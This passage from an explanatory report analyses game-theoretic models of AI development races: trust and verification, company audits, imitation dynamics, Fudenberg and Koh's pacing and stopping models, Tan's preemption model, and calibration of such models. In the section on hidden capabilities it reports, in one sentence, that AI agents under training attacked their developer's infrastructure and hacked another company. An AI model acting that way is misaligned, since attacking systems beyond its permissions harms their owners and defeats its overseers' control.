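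Such proposals face a circular problem, because rivals that distrust each other may refuse to let inspectors in. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, concluded in 1985, from the experience of the United States and the Soviet Union, that political changes were far more likely to shift attitudes to verification than the reverse. In the running example, v would then depend on trust. Suppose that v = 3T and b = 1, and that developers respond in a straight line. Then

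dT/dt = T(−0.6 + 2.5T − 2.1T²)

Trust now has stable equilibria at 0 and 0.86, with a tipping point at 0.33, where it used to settle. Its final level again depends on its history, this time without an S-shaped response. A temporary verification programme would have to begin when the parties are least willing to accept one.

### What company audits would add

The White House has announced dates for carrying out an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

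Audits like these could reduce accidents whether or not they affect trust, but they would raise v only if rivals found them convincing. None of the commitments that Reuters lists requires auditors to share findings with the other companies, and a rival may doubt an auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays. The audits also check whether models behave safely, for example whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. They would not show how much effort a company puts into capability, which is what racing means in the running example. And because all six companies are American, the audits do little to reassure anyone about China.

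An auditor also needs to know which system it is testing. *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* summarises a 2026 conference where a speaker named Bucknall pointed out that companies can switch between versions of a model or update it without telling anyone. Possible remedies range from disclosure rules to secure hardware that certifies which version is running. Without such a remedy, a clean audit in January would be weak evidence about the system customers use in March.

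Acemoglu and Wolitzky's results suggest that having inspectors tell both developers what they concluded would be an inexpensive improvement. Each developer would then know when its rival had received a false alarm, and could treat the rival's next move as a reaction instead of an attack. In their model, this knowledge determines whether the two sides eventually reach peace or remain trapped in conflict permanently. The trust equation cannot show this benefit because it does not distinguish between what a developer has seen and what it knows its rival has seen.

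### When openness sharpens a race

Trust in the running example depends on what developers know about each other's conduct. Verification can provide this knowledge, but it can also reveal how capable a rival is, which may make a race more dangerous. For example, inspectors who count a company's chips to check that it is following the rules also learn how large a system it could build.

In Armstrong and colleagues' game, public knowledge of capabilities could increase the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the later work on technology races, traces this result to how **decisive** the race is. A race is more decisive when a small advantage does more to improve the chance of winning. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, even the smallest advantage guarantees a win. When luck also plays a large part, developers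 gain less by cutting corners, and Emery and colleagues find that publishing capabilities then often makes the race safer than leaving each developer to know only its own.

It is unclear which case describes AI. A race to build the first self-improving system could be very decisive, while a market where several companies sell similar products is much less so.

The running example gives another reason for caution. Two evenly matched developers spent more on safety because their information about each other was out of date. With up-to-date information, their safety share would fall to 50%, and the gap between capability and safety would stop shrinking.

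Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification may also leak secrets. If a follower could copy what inspectors saw, the lead would shrink and the leader would take less care. If rivals learned only whether a training run had stayed within the limit, much less would leak than through an inspector's full report. Devices on the chips might eventually provide such a check, but until they are reliable, the draft treaty depends on inspectors with physical access.

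## Letting developers choose their speed

In the running example, the follower cuts its safety share by 0.2 for each unit of the leader's lead. It would do the same if a new law made it pay for every accident, or if the hazard rate doubled, because neither appears in its rule. A fixed rule can describe developers' past behavior and still fail to predict what they do when policy changes.

Suppose researchers had measured the figure of 0.2 in years when the winner of a race took the whole market. If a government then required winners to share their profits, followers would lose less by falling behind and would have less reason to cut safety. A model that kept the figure at 0.2 would not show this change. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in the 1970s that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another.

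Modellers can instead let developers imitate whichever strategy has earned the most, or let each developer choose its best response to what it expects its rival to do. Either way, a policy can change behaviour by changing what each choice earns. Imitators respond only after another developer has profited from a new strategy, whereas developers that optimise can respond as soon as they learn of the policy. The running example keeps its fixed rules because they are easier to follow. It can therefore show what happens if developers follow those rules, but not whether a policy would make them behave differently.

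### Copying what pays

The standard equation for imitation is the **replicator equation**. If x is the fraction of developers using a strategy, f is what the strategy earns and f̄ is the average earnings of all developers, then

dx/dt = x(f − f̄)

A strategy spreads if it earns more than average, but slowly while it is rare, because there are few examples to copy. With only two strategies, where a fraction x of developers is unsafe and the rest are safe, the equation becomes

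dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_U − f_S)

The earnings f_U and f_S have to come from a model of the race. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which developers reach "AI supremacy" in some field after W rounds of work. Two developers share a benefit b in each round, in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish all the rounds wins a prize B. A safe developer pays a cost c in each round. An unsafe developer pays nothing and works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. If a regulator catches it in a round, it also earns nothing for that round.

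Developers can be always safe, always unsafe or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its opponent's previous move.

When supremacy is close, the prize is worth far more per round than the benefit b, so the prize alone gives a good approximation. Measured in units of B/W, the average earnings per round are:

| Strategy | Against a safe opponent | Against an unsafe opponent |
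|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Developers all earn more by being safe if 0.5 > (1 − p)s/2, or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/s. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, p must exceed 33%.

At a setback risk of 60%, safe developers earn 0.5 − 0.5x on average and unsafe ones earn 0.6 − 0.3x, so unsafe ones always earn 0.1 + 0.2x more. Unsafe development therefore takes over from any starting point, and average earnings fall from 0.5 to 0.3 as it spreads. Above a risk of 67%, the equation has a tipping point. At 70%, unsafe development takes over only if more than 18% of developers start out unsafe, and at 90% only if more than 82% do.

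Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers instead of using this ODE. One developer compares its earnings with another's, and the more the other earns, the more likely the first is to copy its strategy. Chance can carry such a population past a tipping point, so they report the share of time that each strategy prevails in the long run. In a short race, the unsafe strategy prevails up to a setback risk of 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% in this case. At that risk, the replicator equation's tipping point reaches one half.

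### When regulation helps

When the risk is between 33% and 78%, developers drift into unsafe work although they would all earn more by being safe. Han and colleagues conclude that in a short race, regulation against unsafe work raises welfare only in this range. Above it, developers choose safety anyway, and below it, they gain as a group from taking the risk. The range grows when more developers take part in each race, since a single unsafe developer is enough to beat the rest. Conditionally safe developers make no difference, because the unsafe developer already has a decisive head start by the time they retaliate.

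In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize. With b = 4, c = 1 and B = 10,000, this is true of races longer than about 10,000 rounds. Safe strategies often prevail in such races, even where unsafe ones would earn more. For example, with a 40% risk of a setback and a 10% chance of being caught, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe developers each earn about 1.19. Han and colleagues infer that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

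That inference is weak at low rates of detection. A conditionally safe developer facing an unsafe one plays unsafe in nearly every round, yet its payoff formula includes no risk of a setback. If it ran the same 40% risk as its opponent, the unsafe strategy would prevail in this example without encouragement. The model also measures welfare as the developers' average earnings, so a regulator that counted harm to the public would have reason to intervene in more cases.

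### The call to pace the frontier

Modeling developers as imitators works for practices that many of them try many times. But developers can't learn from a mistake that ends the whole industry, so a model of that danger needs developers that look ahead. Fudenberg and Koh built such a model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which was motivated by a public debate in 2026.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune reported that they included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but in September Amodei went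 further and argued that companies should slow down now.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's plan, in which companies would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek global coordination.

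According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but President Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Others doubt that a company can restrain a race it is helping to lead. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic could also set an example from second place.

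Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

### Two firms that plan ahead

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) at every moment, and its capability A is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold X rises at a fixed rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. The distance above safety is

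D = max(A₁, A₂) − X

so only the leading firm's capability counts. The hazard rate h is zero when D is zero or negative. Above the threshold it is positive and may rise with D. This is a state risk, so firms that pause above the threshold remain in danger until safety catches up.

Before a disaster, firm 1 earns profits at a yearly rate of

e^(αA₁ − βA₂)

Its own capability raises its profits at rate α and its rival's lowers them at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Each firm maximises

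∫ e^(−rt) × S(t) × e^(αA₁ − βA₂) dt

where r is the discount rate and S(t) is the survival probability. Development itself costs nothing.

In an invented example, α = 0.3, β = 0.2, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15 per year, and the hazard rate is constant above the threshold. Both firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If they race at full speed, their profits grow by α − β = 10% a year until a disaster. If they pace, moving only as fast as safety advances, their profits grow half as fast but there is no danger.

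A stream of profits that grows at rate m is worth 1/(r + h − m) times its current yearly level. Therefore

value of joint pacing = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

value of joint racing = 1/(0.15 + h − 0.10) = 1/(0.05 + h)

Racing and pacing pay the firms equally when the hazard rate h is 5%, and above that, pacing pays both firms more. In general, pacing pays more when the hazard rate exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth the firms give up by slowing down together.

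### Why racing can survive

At a hazard rate of 10%, joint racing is worth 6.7 times current profits, compared with 10 times for joint pacing. Racing can still be an equilibrium, because neither firm can bring about joint pacing on its own.

A firm that slows from full speed to half speed gives up 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% a year in profit growth. It gets back 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% if its rival slows too, for a net loss of 5%, but nothing if the rival keeps racing. When the firms are level, slowing down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because the rival's capability then determines how far capability exceeds safety. A leader can reduce the danger by itself, but only until the follower catches up, and slowing down is worth the lost profit growth only if the hazard rate is above 15%.

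The table gives the value of each course of action to a leader that is at the safety threshold and half a unit ahead, with a hazard rate of 10%. Values are multiples of the leader's current yearly profits. If the leader slows to half speed while its rival races, the rival catches up in a year.

| What the firms do | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Both race throughout | 6.7 |
| Leader slows, and both pace once level | 9.1 |
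| Leader slows, rival never does, and both race once level | 6.4 |

The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects its rival to join it.

Fudenberg and Koh study two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm always moves at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while a leader chooses how far above safety to go and then waits for its rival or safety to catch up. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move along it. If they are moderately above it, they pause until safety catches up.

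The solution concept is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and safety, and neither firm could gain by changing its strategy in any situation. The equilibrium strategies depend on the hazard rate.

| Hazard rate in the invented case | Racing is an equilibrium | Pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Yes | No |
| 5% to 15% | Yes | Yes |
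| Above 15% | No | Yes |

Below 5%, a firm that races forever earns at least the joint-racing value whatever its rival does, so no threat can persuade it to pace. In general, this upper limit is (1 − g)α. If the hazard rate rises with the distance above safety, both conditions use a single "effective" hazard rate instead.

In the middle range, the model does not predict which equilibrium the firms will reach. Public commitments might matter most here, because both firms prefer pacing and each mainly needs to believe that the other will pace too. Below 5%, the same commitments would achieve little.

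Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limits would fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, because firms would give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. At a hazard rate of 10%, two equally capable firms prefer pausing to racing only while their capability is less than about 1.6 units above safety, a gap they would reach after just over three years of both racing. Once the gap is larger, waiting for safety to catch up would take more than three years and carry at least a 28% chance of disaster, so both would rather keep racing.

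Firms can also base their choices on what happened earlier. For instance, both could pace and threaten to race forever if either stops pacing. When racing is an equilibrium, this threat sustains pacing under the same condition as before, that pacing gives a higher payoff than racing. Fudenberg and Koh also find that some history-dependent arrangements, in which the firms take turns at risky development, give both firms a higher payoff than pacing does. The invented case meets their conditions for this at a hazard rate of 10%. The arrangement that is best for the firms is therefore not always the safest.

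### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use new systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L before a capability becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm that secretly races can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival responds by racing.

In the invented case with a 10% hazard rate, cheating on a pacing arrangement is worth

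20 − 13.3e^(−0.05L)

With no lag, this value is 6.7, the same as for joint racing. It reaches 10, the value of pacing, at a lag of 5.8 years, so pacing can last only if the lag is shorter than that. At lower hazard rates, pacing can withstand only much shorter periods of secrecy.

| Hazard rate | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.5% | 6 months |
| 6% | 1 year |
| 7% | 2 years |
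| 10% | 5.8 years |

At hazard rates of 15% or more, firms keep pacing themselves however long the lag in detecting cheating. Placing outside evaluators inside a company could in effect shorten that lag, so the result supports the first step of Amodei's plan. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, openness could increase the danger because it let a team work out how much safety to sacrifice, whereas here it lets a firm respond to cheating.

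The calculation assumes that internal systems are harmless until their release, but events in 2026 cast doubt on this. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 468* that AI agents OpenAI was training attacked the company's own infrastructure and then hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If hidden systems are dangerous before release, a cheating firm faces the danger sooner and has less reason to cheat, but its rival is exposed without knowing it.

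### When stopping is final

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, both indicated they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine why in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, two firms develop at the same constant speed, and each decides only when to stop permanently. The hazard is a transition risk, meaning that it comes from developing new technology and disappears once both firms have stopped.

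Suppose profits follow the same formula as before, with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, and the hazard rate starts at 5% a year and grows at a continuous rate of 20% a year. Each firm sees immediately if the other stops. A firm developing alone would continue until the hazard rate reached α, or 30% a year, because until then the gain in profits from another step outweighs the added risk. If one firm stopped earlier, the other would still continue to 30%. Both therefore stop there, after nine years, and the chance of a disaster by then is 71%.

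If the firms could sign a binding agreement, they would stop when the hazard rate reached α − β, or 10%. That would take three and a half years and carry a 22% chance of disaster. Perfect transparency thus limits how far the race goes, but still allows far more danger than the firms would choose together. Fudenberg and Koh expect that firms able to restart could sometimes agree to stop earlier, because each could threaten to resume. Such threats help sustain pacing in their other paper.

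Monitoring is rarely immediate, so in the model each firm also learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the average delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, because a firm that stopped would lose too much before its rival followed. In the main numerical example, the hazard rate is extreme, at 100% a year, and the critical average delay is 15 years. With a shorter average delay, both firms eventually stop, although each would prefer the other to stop first.

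### Doubts about the rival

The 15-year figure assumes that each firm is certain its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Trust here is a belief about what kind of firm the rival is, not a stock that grows with good conduct as in the running example. With an average detection delay of two years, their numerical example gives these results:

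| Believed chance that the rival is rational | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust rises |

If the believed chance is 50%, for example, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4%. The thresholds are low because disaster would otherwise come within about a year on average, so even a small chance of cooperation is worth taking.

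Better monitoring can make things worse. At a believed chance of 8.3%, two rational firms can both stop immediately if detection takes longer than 28 months on average. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they always race until disaster. Stopping can work again only if detection takes less than 7 months.

A firm can cooperate in two ways. It can stop at the same moment as its rival, without waiting for proof that the rival has stopped, or it can stop first and hope the rival follows. Faster news makes going first more attractive, but a firm also loses less by racing until it has proof. Over the middle range of delays, the firms do neither, because news arrives fast enough to make waiting for proof too tempting for them to stop together, but too slowly for either to go first.

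Clark draws the lesson "trust, but verify" from the paper and calls for companies to share information and for tools to check it. The results support this if the tools work quickly enough or if trust is already fairly high. When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm.

### The suicide region

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion. Two players compete to deploy AGI, which has a value V. Let p now stand for the probability that a system deployed today is safe. If it is safe, the player who deployed it gets V and the other gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose H. Deploying costs I, so the expected payoffs are

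deploying first: pV − (1 − p)H − I

following: −(1 − p)H

The expected loss from disaster is in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I, however large H is.

With p = 0.8, I = 10 and H = 100, players rush to deploy when V is above 12.5, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above 37.5. Tan calls the range between them the suicide region. At V = 25, deploying loses 10 on average and following loses 20, so each player tries to deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling H raises the upper limit to 62.5 but leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring anyone from rushing.

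Tan lets V move at random over time, like a share price, as is usual in studies of when to invest. But the two limits come from comparing payoffs at a single moment, so they would be the same if V followed any other path. Tan acknowledges that the random movement doesn't produce the result, and leaves the best time to deploy to later work.

The result depends much more on what happens if a player waits. The payoff from following assumes that the rival certainly deploys, with the same chance of disaster. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that both get zero if nobody deploys. At V = 25, deploying is then better only if q is above 50%, or above 75% if H doubles to 200. A larger disaster therefore does deter deployment, unless the rival is certain to deploy.

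Tan defends the assumption by arguing that once a race is under way, the opponent accelerates by default. This may be true in the final weeks of a close race, but it is less convincing over several years in which rivals can watch and respond to each other, which is the situation Fudenberg and Koh model.

Under the same equations, even a cautious developer might have reason to hurry. Suppose a player thinks its own system is 80% safe and its rival's only 70% safe. If H is 100, letting the rival go first adds 10 to the expected loss, so the player would deploy first even if V were close to zero. Tan calls this extra incentive a saviour premium. It grows with H, so the developers who fear disaster most may also be the most eager to win.

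Tan proposes sharing the prize or making anyone who deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit. In the example, players rush to deploy once V exceeds 12.5, although deployment is worthwhile only above 62.5 when both players' losses are counted. Guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would raise the first threshold to 62.5. A deposit of 2H would do the same, but Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe and recommends smaller deposits as a partial deterrent.

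### The assumptions behind the results

All four papers use illustrative numbers, so their conclusions come from the structure of the models rather than from measurements of AI companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* reaches the most hopeful conclusions, partly because it assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate even while both firms pause. In the invented case, firms that start one unit above the threshold would wait two years and face an 18% chance of disaster at a 10% annual hazard rate. If safety researchers needed new systems to study, and a pause slowed safety progress from 0.5 to 0.1 units a year, the firms would wait ten years and face a 63% chance of disaster. The firms also cannot invest in safety, so the model does not cover how they would divide their effort between safety and capability.

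A higher hazard can instead encourage firms to continue if the danger is permanent. In an extension of *Racing to Ruin*, existing technology remains dangerous forever and safety never catches up, so stopping only prevents the risk from rising further. In an example with α = 0.3 and a 15% discount rate, another year of development would add 7 percentage points to the hazard rate. A firm stops if the existing hazard rate is 5% but continues if it is 15%, because it then has less of a future to protect. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

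Both of their models have two firms. That may fairly describe the very front of the race, which Alberto considers dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI. But the most capable system determines the danger, so one firm that refuses to slow down can endanger all others. If each rival has a 90% chance of being rational, a firm with one rival can be 90% confident that everyone else might cooperate, whereas a firm with five rivals can be only 59% confident. When every stop is visible at once and everyone is known to be rational, the limit on how far the race goes also holds for more than two firms.

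The firms in both models fear disaster only because it would end their own profits. They would be more willing to slow down if they also cared about harm to the public, as Fudenberg and Koh point out in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They would be less willing if they expected to survive a disaster. In the invented case, if disasters could recur and each one halved both firms' profits instead of ending them, joint pacing would be more profitable than joint racing only above a hazard rate of 10% a year, twice the original threshold.

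## Running, calibrating and testing the whole model

The running example now has all its equations, so it can produce the figure people most often want from a race model, a probability of disaster. Two equally capable developers start with no gap between capability and safety. The growth rates r_C and r_S are both 1 per year, and so are the verification rate v and the breach rate b. Neither developer has a lead to react to. Writing X for the cumulative hazard, the whole model is

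dc/dt = 1 − s

dz/dt = s

dT/dt = s − T

dX/dt = 0.02 × (c − z), or zero when c is below z

The safety share s depends on trust, either through the straight line s = 0.1 + 0.7T or through the S-curve.

### Three runs

If trust starts at an equilibrium, the safety share never changes and the arithmetic fits on a few lines. The gap grows by 1 − 2s a year, so after ten years it is 10 × (1 − 2s). The hazard rate has then risen in a straight line from zero to 0.2 × (1 − 2s), and the area under that line is

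X = ½ × 10 × 0.2 × (1 − 2s) = 1 − 2s

With the straight-line response, s is one third, so X is also one third. The chance of survival is e^(−1/3), or 72%, which leaves a 28% chance of disaster.

| Response and starting trust | Safety share | Gap after 10 years | Cumulative hazard | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, low trust | 0.10 | 7.9 | 0.79 | 55% |
| Straight line | 0.33 | 3.3 | 0.33 | 28% |
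| S-curve, high trust | 0.75 | −4.9 | 0 | 0% |

The two S-curve runs differ only in whether trust starts at 0.10 or 0.75. The straight-line run differs from them only in the shape of one curve and in starting at that curve's equilibrium. All three runs use the same growth rates, verification and hazard per unit of gap. The chance of disaster therefore ranges from zero to more than half without any change in how dangerous AI is assumed to be.

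The zero results partly from the hazard rule, which allows no risk while safety is ahead. The table also applies one hazard rate to the whole race. If each developer faced that hazard independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be 80% in the low-trust run and 49% with the straight line. High trust also slows capability growth, which the table doesn't show. After ten years, the high-trust developers' systems are about 13 times as capable as at the start, compared with about 7,900 times for the low-trust pair.

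### Solving the equations by computer

When trust starts away from an equilibrium, the safety share keeps changing, so a computer has to solve the equations in steps. The month-by-month calculation for the list of safety problems used the simplest procedure, **Euler's method**, which holds every flow constant during a step. A common alternative, the fourth-order **Runge–Kutta method**, calculates the flows four times per step (once at the start, twice in the middle and once at the end) and uses their weighted average.

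Before relying on the code, a modeller can test it on a case with a known answer. With the straight-line response, dT/dt = 0.1 − 0.3T. If trust starts at zero, the exact solution is T = (1 − e^(−0.3t))/3.

| Method | Step | Trust after 5 years | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | | 0.25896 | |
| Euler | 1 year | 0.27731 | 0.01835 |
| Euler | 0.1 years | 0.26064 | 0.00169 |
| Runge–Kutta | 1 year | 0.25895 | 0.00001 |

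Runge–Kutta needs 20 calculations of the flows, compared with 50 for Euler's method with the shorter step, and its error is more than 100 times smaller. The S-curve has no such simple solution, so the modeller tests the code on the straight line and then changes only the response. Another check works for any response. The rates of change of log capability and log safety add up to 1, so c + z must be 10 after ten years.

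Some models need short steps even when little is changing. Suppose inspectors report continuously, so v and b are both 100 per year. If trust on the S-curve starts at 0.757, just above the high equilibrium, it should settle back within weeks. Euler's method with monthly steps instead gives 0.695, then 0.993, then −0.765. Each step overshoots by more than the last, and only steps shorter than about ten days prevent this. A system is **stiff** when one fast-changing quantity forces such short steps on a simulation whose other quantities change slowly. Implicit methods handle stiffness by calculating the flows from the values at the end of the step. They must solve an equation at each step, but they stay stable with much longer steps.

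A trust of −0.765 makes no sense, and the trust equation itself can never produce it. Resetting negative values to zero would hide the mistake and could leave the developers at the wrong equilibrium. A safer approach is to track the log-odds of trust, y = ln(T/(1 − T)), which can take any value:

dy/dt = vs/T − b(1 − s)/(1 − T)

Converting y back to T always gives a number between 0 and 1. But the reaction rule gives the follower a negative safety share once the lead passes 2.5, so the modeller should set a minimum of zero.

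### Calibrating capability growth

**Calibration** means choosing a model's numbers so that its output matches measurements. Capability has the most data. The browser maker Mozilla fitted a trend to METR's time horizons, this time for tasks that AI models complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that in this fit, the horizons of closed models, which people can use only through the developer's own service, double every 5.5 months, or grow by about 1.5 log units a year.

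The observed growth rate of 1.5 equals r_C(1 − s), where s is the share of effort that developers spend on safety, so capability data alone cannot determine r_C. It is about 1.7 if s is 10% and about 3 if s is 50%. With r_S still at 1, the safety share that keeps the gap constant is 63% in the first case and 75% in the second.

Calibration also depends on the choice of capability measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed tracking log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text after its initial training, and basing limits on development partly on it. The value on OpenAI's internal code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and to 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. But Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored much the same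 as GPT-4, despite coming almost three years later, because most of the progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. A modeller who calibrated on perplexity would find almost no growth in years when time horizons grew quickly.

Perplexity also has an unknown floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed a third of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.3, and 59% if it were 0.6. One company's figures can't show how far ahead of another it is, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that other labs' figures are not available.

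### Calibrating the lead

The best public data on leads compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. At r_C = 1, a three-month lead is

0.25 years × 1 per year = 0.25 log units

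which makes the leader about 28% more capable. Strictly, this assumes that the leader spent those months on capability alone. If it devoted half its effort to safety, three months would be worth only 0.125. At the rate in Mozilla's fit, they would be worth 0.38.

With κ = 0.2, a lead of 0.25 moves each developer's safety share by 5 percentage points. If both developers react, the follower's gap eventually widens by 0.25, which adds half a percentage point a year to its hazard rate. In this example, a lead of this size therefore has little effect compared with trust.

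But the size of the lag depends on the test. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the lag in hacking ability at about twice Raschka's figure for general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier measured a lag of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. The private-test figure may be more accurate, because developers can tune their models to public tests.

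Lags also fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the pace of research. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by one day each day afterward. A smooth equation describes something like the average over many releases, so fitting it to a single date can mislead. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The gap between open and closed models is also only a proxy for one developer's lead over its closest rival, which could be much smaller.

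### Safety effort, trust and the rest

There is little data on safety effort. Researchers at OpenAI documented 77% more workweeks on safety and alignment in September 2026 than in January, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). But the model needs safety's share of all effort, which can't be calculated from a growth rate alone. Human workweeks also omit a rising amount of AI labour. The median researcher's daily use of AI agents reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up 62% in a month. In a hypothetical case where 15% of human work and 5% of an equal amount of AI labour go to safety, the true share is 10%, but counting only human work would give 15%.

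The remaining quantities are in a worse position.

| Quantity | Available evidence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Log safety, z | Tests of how existing systems behave | No test shows the most capable system a developer could handle |
| Trust, T | Agreements, public statements, experiments with volunteers | No accepted scale, and companies can bluff |
| Verification and breach rates, v and b | Research on other kinds of organisations | Few observed cases of AI developers checking one another |
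| Response of safety to trust | None that fixes the curve's shape | Nobody has measured trust and safety effort together |
| Hazard per unit of gap | Expert judgement | No disaster of the relevant kind, and no measure of the gap |

When modellers lack data for a parameter, they borrow a figure from elsewhere or guess. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft thesis about a race between two teams that each choose once, does so openly. To estimate enmity, Currie looks at how the winners of the Second World War treated the losers. By 1980 Japan's output per person was around 77% of America's, which suggests that losing a race costs a country 20% to 30% of its consumption. The thesis also sets the risk from AI without any safety work at 90% and assumes that safety work can remove nine-tenths of it.

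Currie sets the leader's advantage in the cost of computing power at 1.6, based on the position of the United States relative to China. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Both figures are sensible proxies for "advantage", but they are far apart. The ratio reflects how much each country spends as well as the price it pays, so it doesn't show that 1.6 is wrong.

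### Changing the numbers

A simple sensitivity analysis of the straight-line run, where the chance of disaster was 28%, raises one number at a time by 10%.

| Number raised by 10% | New chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Rise in safety share per unit of trust (0.7 to 0.77) | 12% |
| Verification rate | 20% |
| Safety share at zero trust (0.1 to 0.11) | 23% |
| Rate of safety progress, r_S | 26% |
| Hazard per unit of gap | 31% |
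| Rate of capability growth, r_C | 33% |

The slope of the response has the largest effect because trust and safety reinforce each other. Trust settles at 0.1/(1 − slope), and raising the slope from 0.70 to 0.77 shrinks the denominator by almost a quarter. Nobody has measured this slope, though it has more effect than capability growth, which is the best measured of the six numbers.

Changing one number at a time can miss effects that need two changes at once. For example, when developers are stuck at low trust on the S-curve, raising v by 30% leaves them stuck, and so does raising the curve's floor from 0.10 to 0.13 with its ceiling unchanged. Making both changes removes the low equilibrium, and trust climbs to the high one. Currie's thesis, like many papers, varies its parameters one at a time, so its tests could miss such combinations.

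**Monte Carlo sampling** deals with combinations by drawing random values for the uncertain numbers, running the model for each draw and counting the outcomes. For a single number, the counts can be worked out by hand. Let v/b fall anywhere between 0.5 and 2 with equal probability. On the S-curve, only low trust is possible below a ratio of 0.67 and only high trust above 1.52, so

only low trust: (0.67 − 0.5)/1.5 = 11%

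only high trust: (2 − 1.52)/1.5 = 32%

The other 57% of draws allow either, depending on where trust starts.

These percentages depend on the sampling as much as on the model. Another modeller might consider b/v the natural ratio and draw it evenly from 0.5 to 2. The range of possibilities is the same, but now 33% of draws allow only low trust and 10% only high trust, which nearly reverses the result. Giving every value equal weight is therefore not a neutral choice, because the result depends on which ratio is drawn.

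### Changing the equations

Sampling varies the numbers in one set of equations but not the form of the equations. EleutherAI's result that 35% of sampled worlds end well, for instance, depends on the form of its equations. In the running example, the same even draws of v/b give quite different answers when that form changes. The table shows the chance of disaster within ten years, starting from a time when trust has settled and the gap is zero.

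| Response and starting trust | Draws with no risk | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
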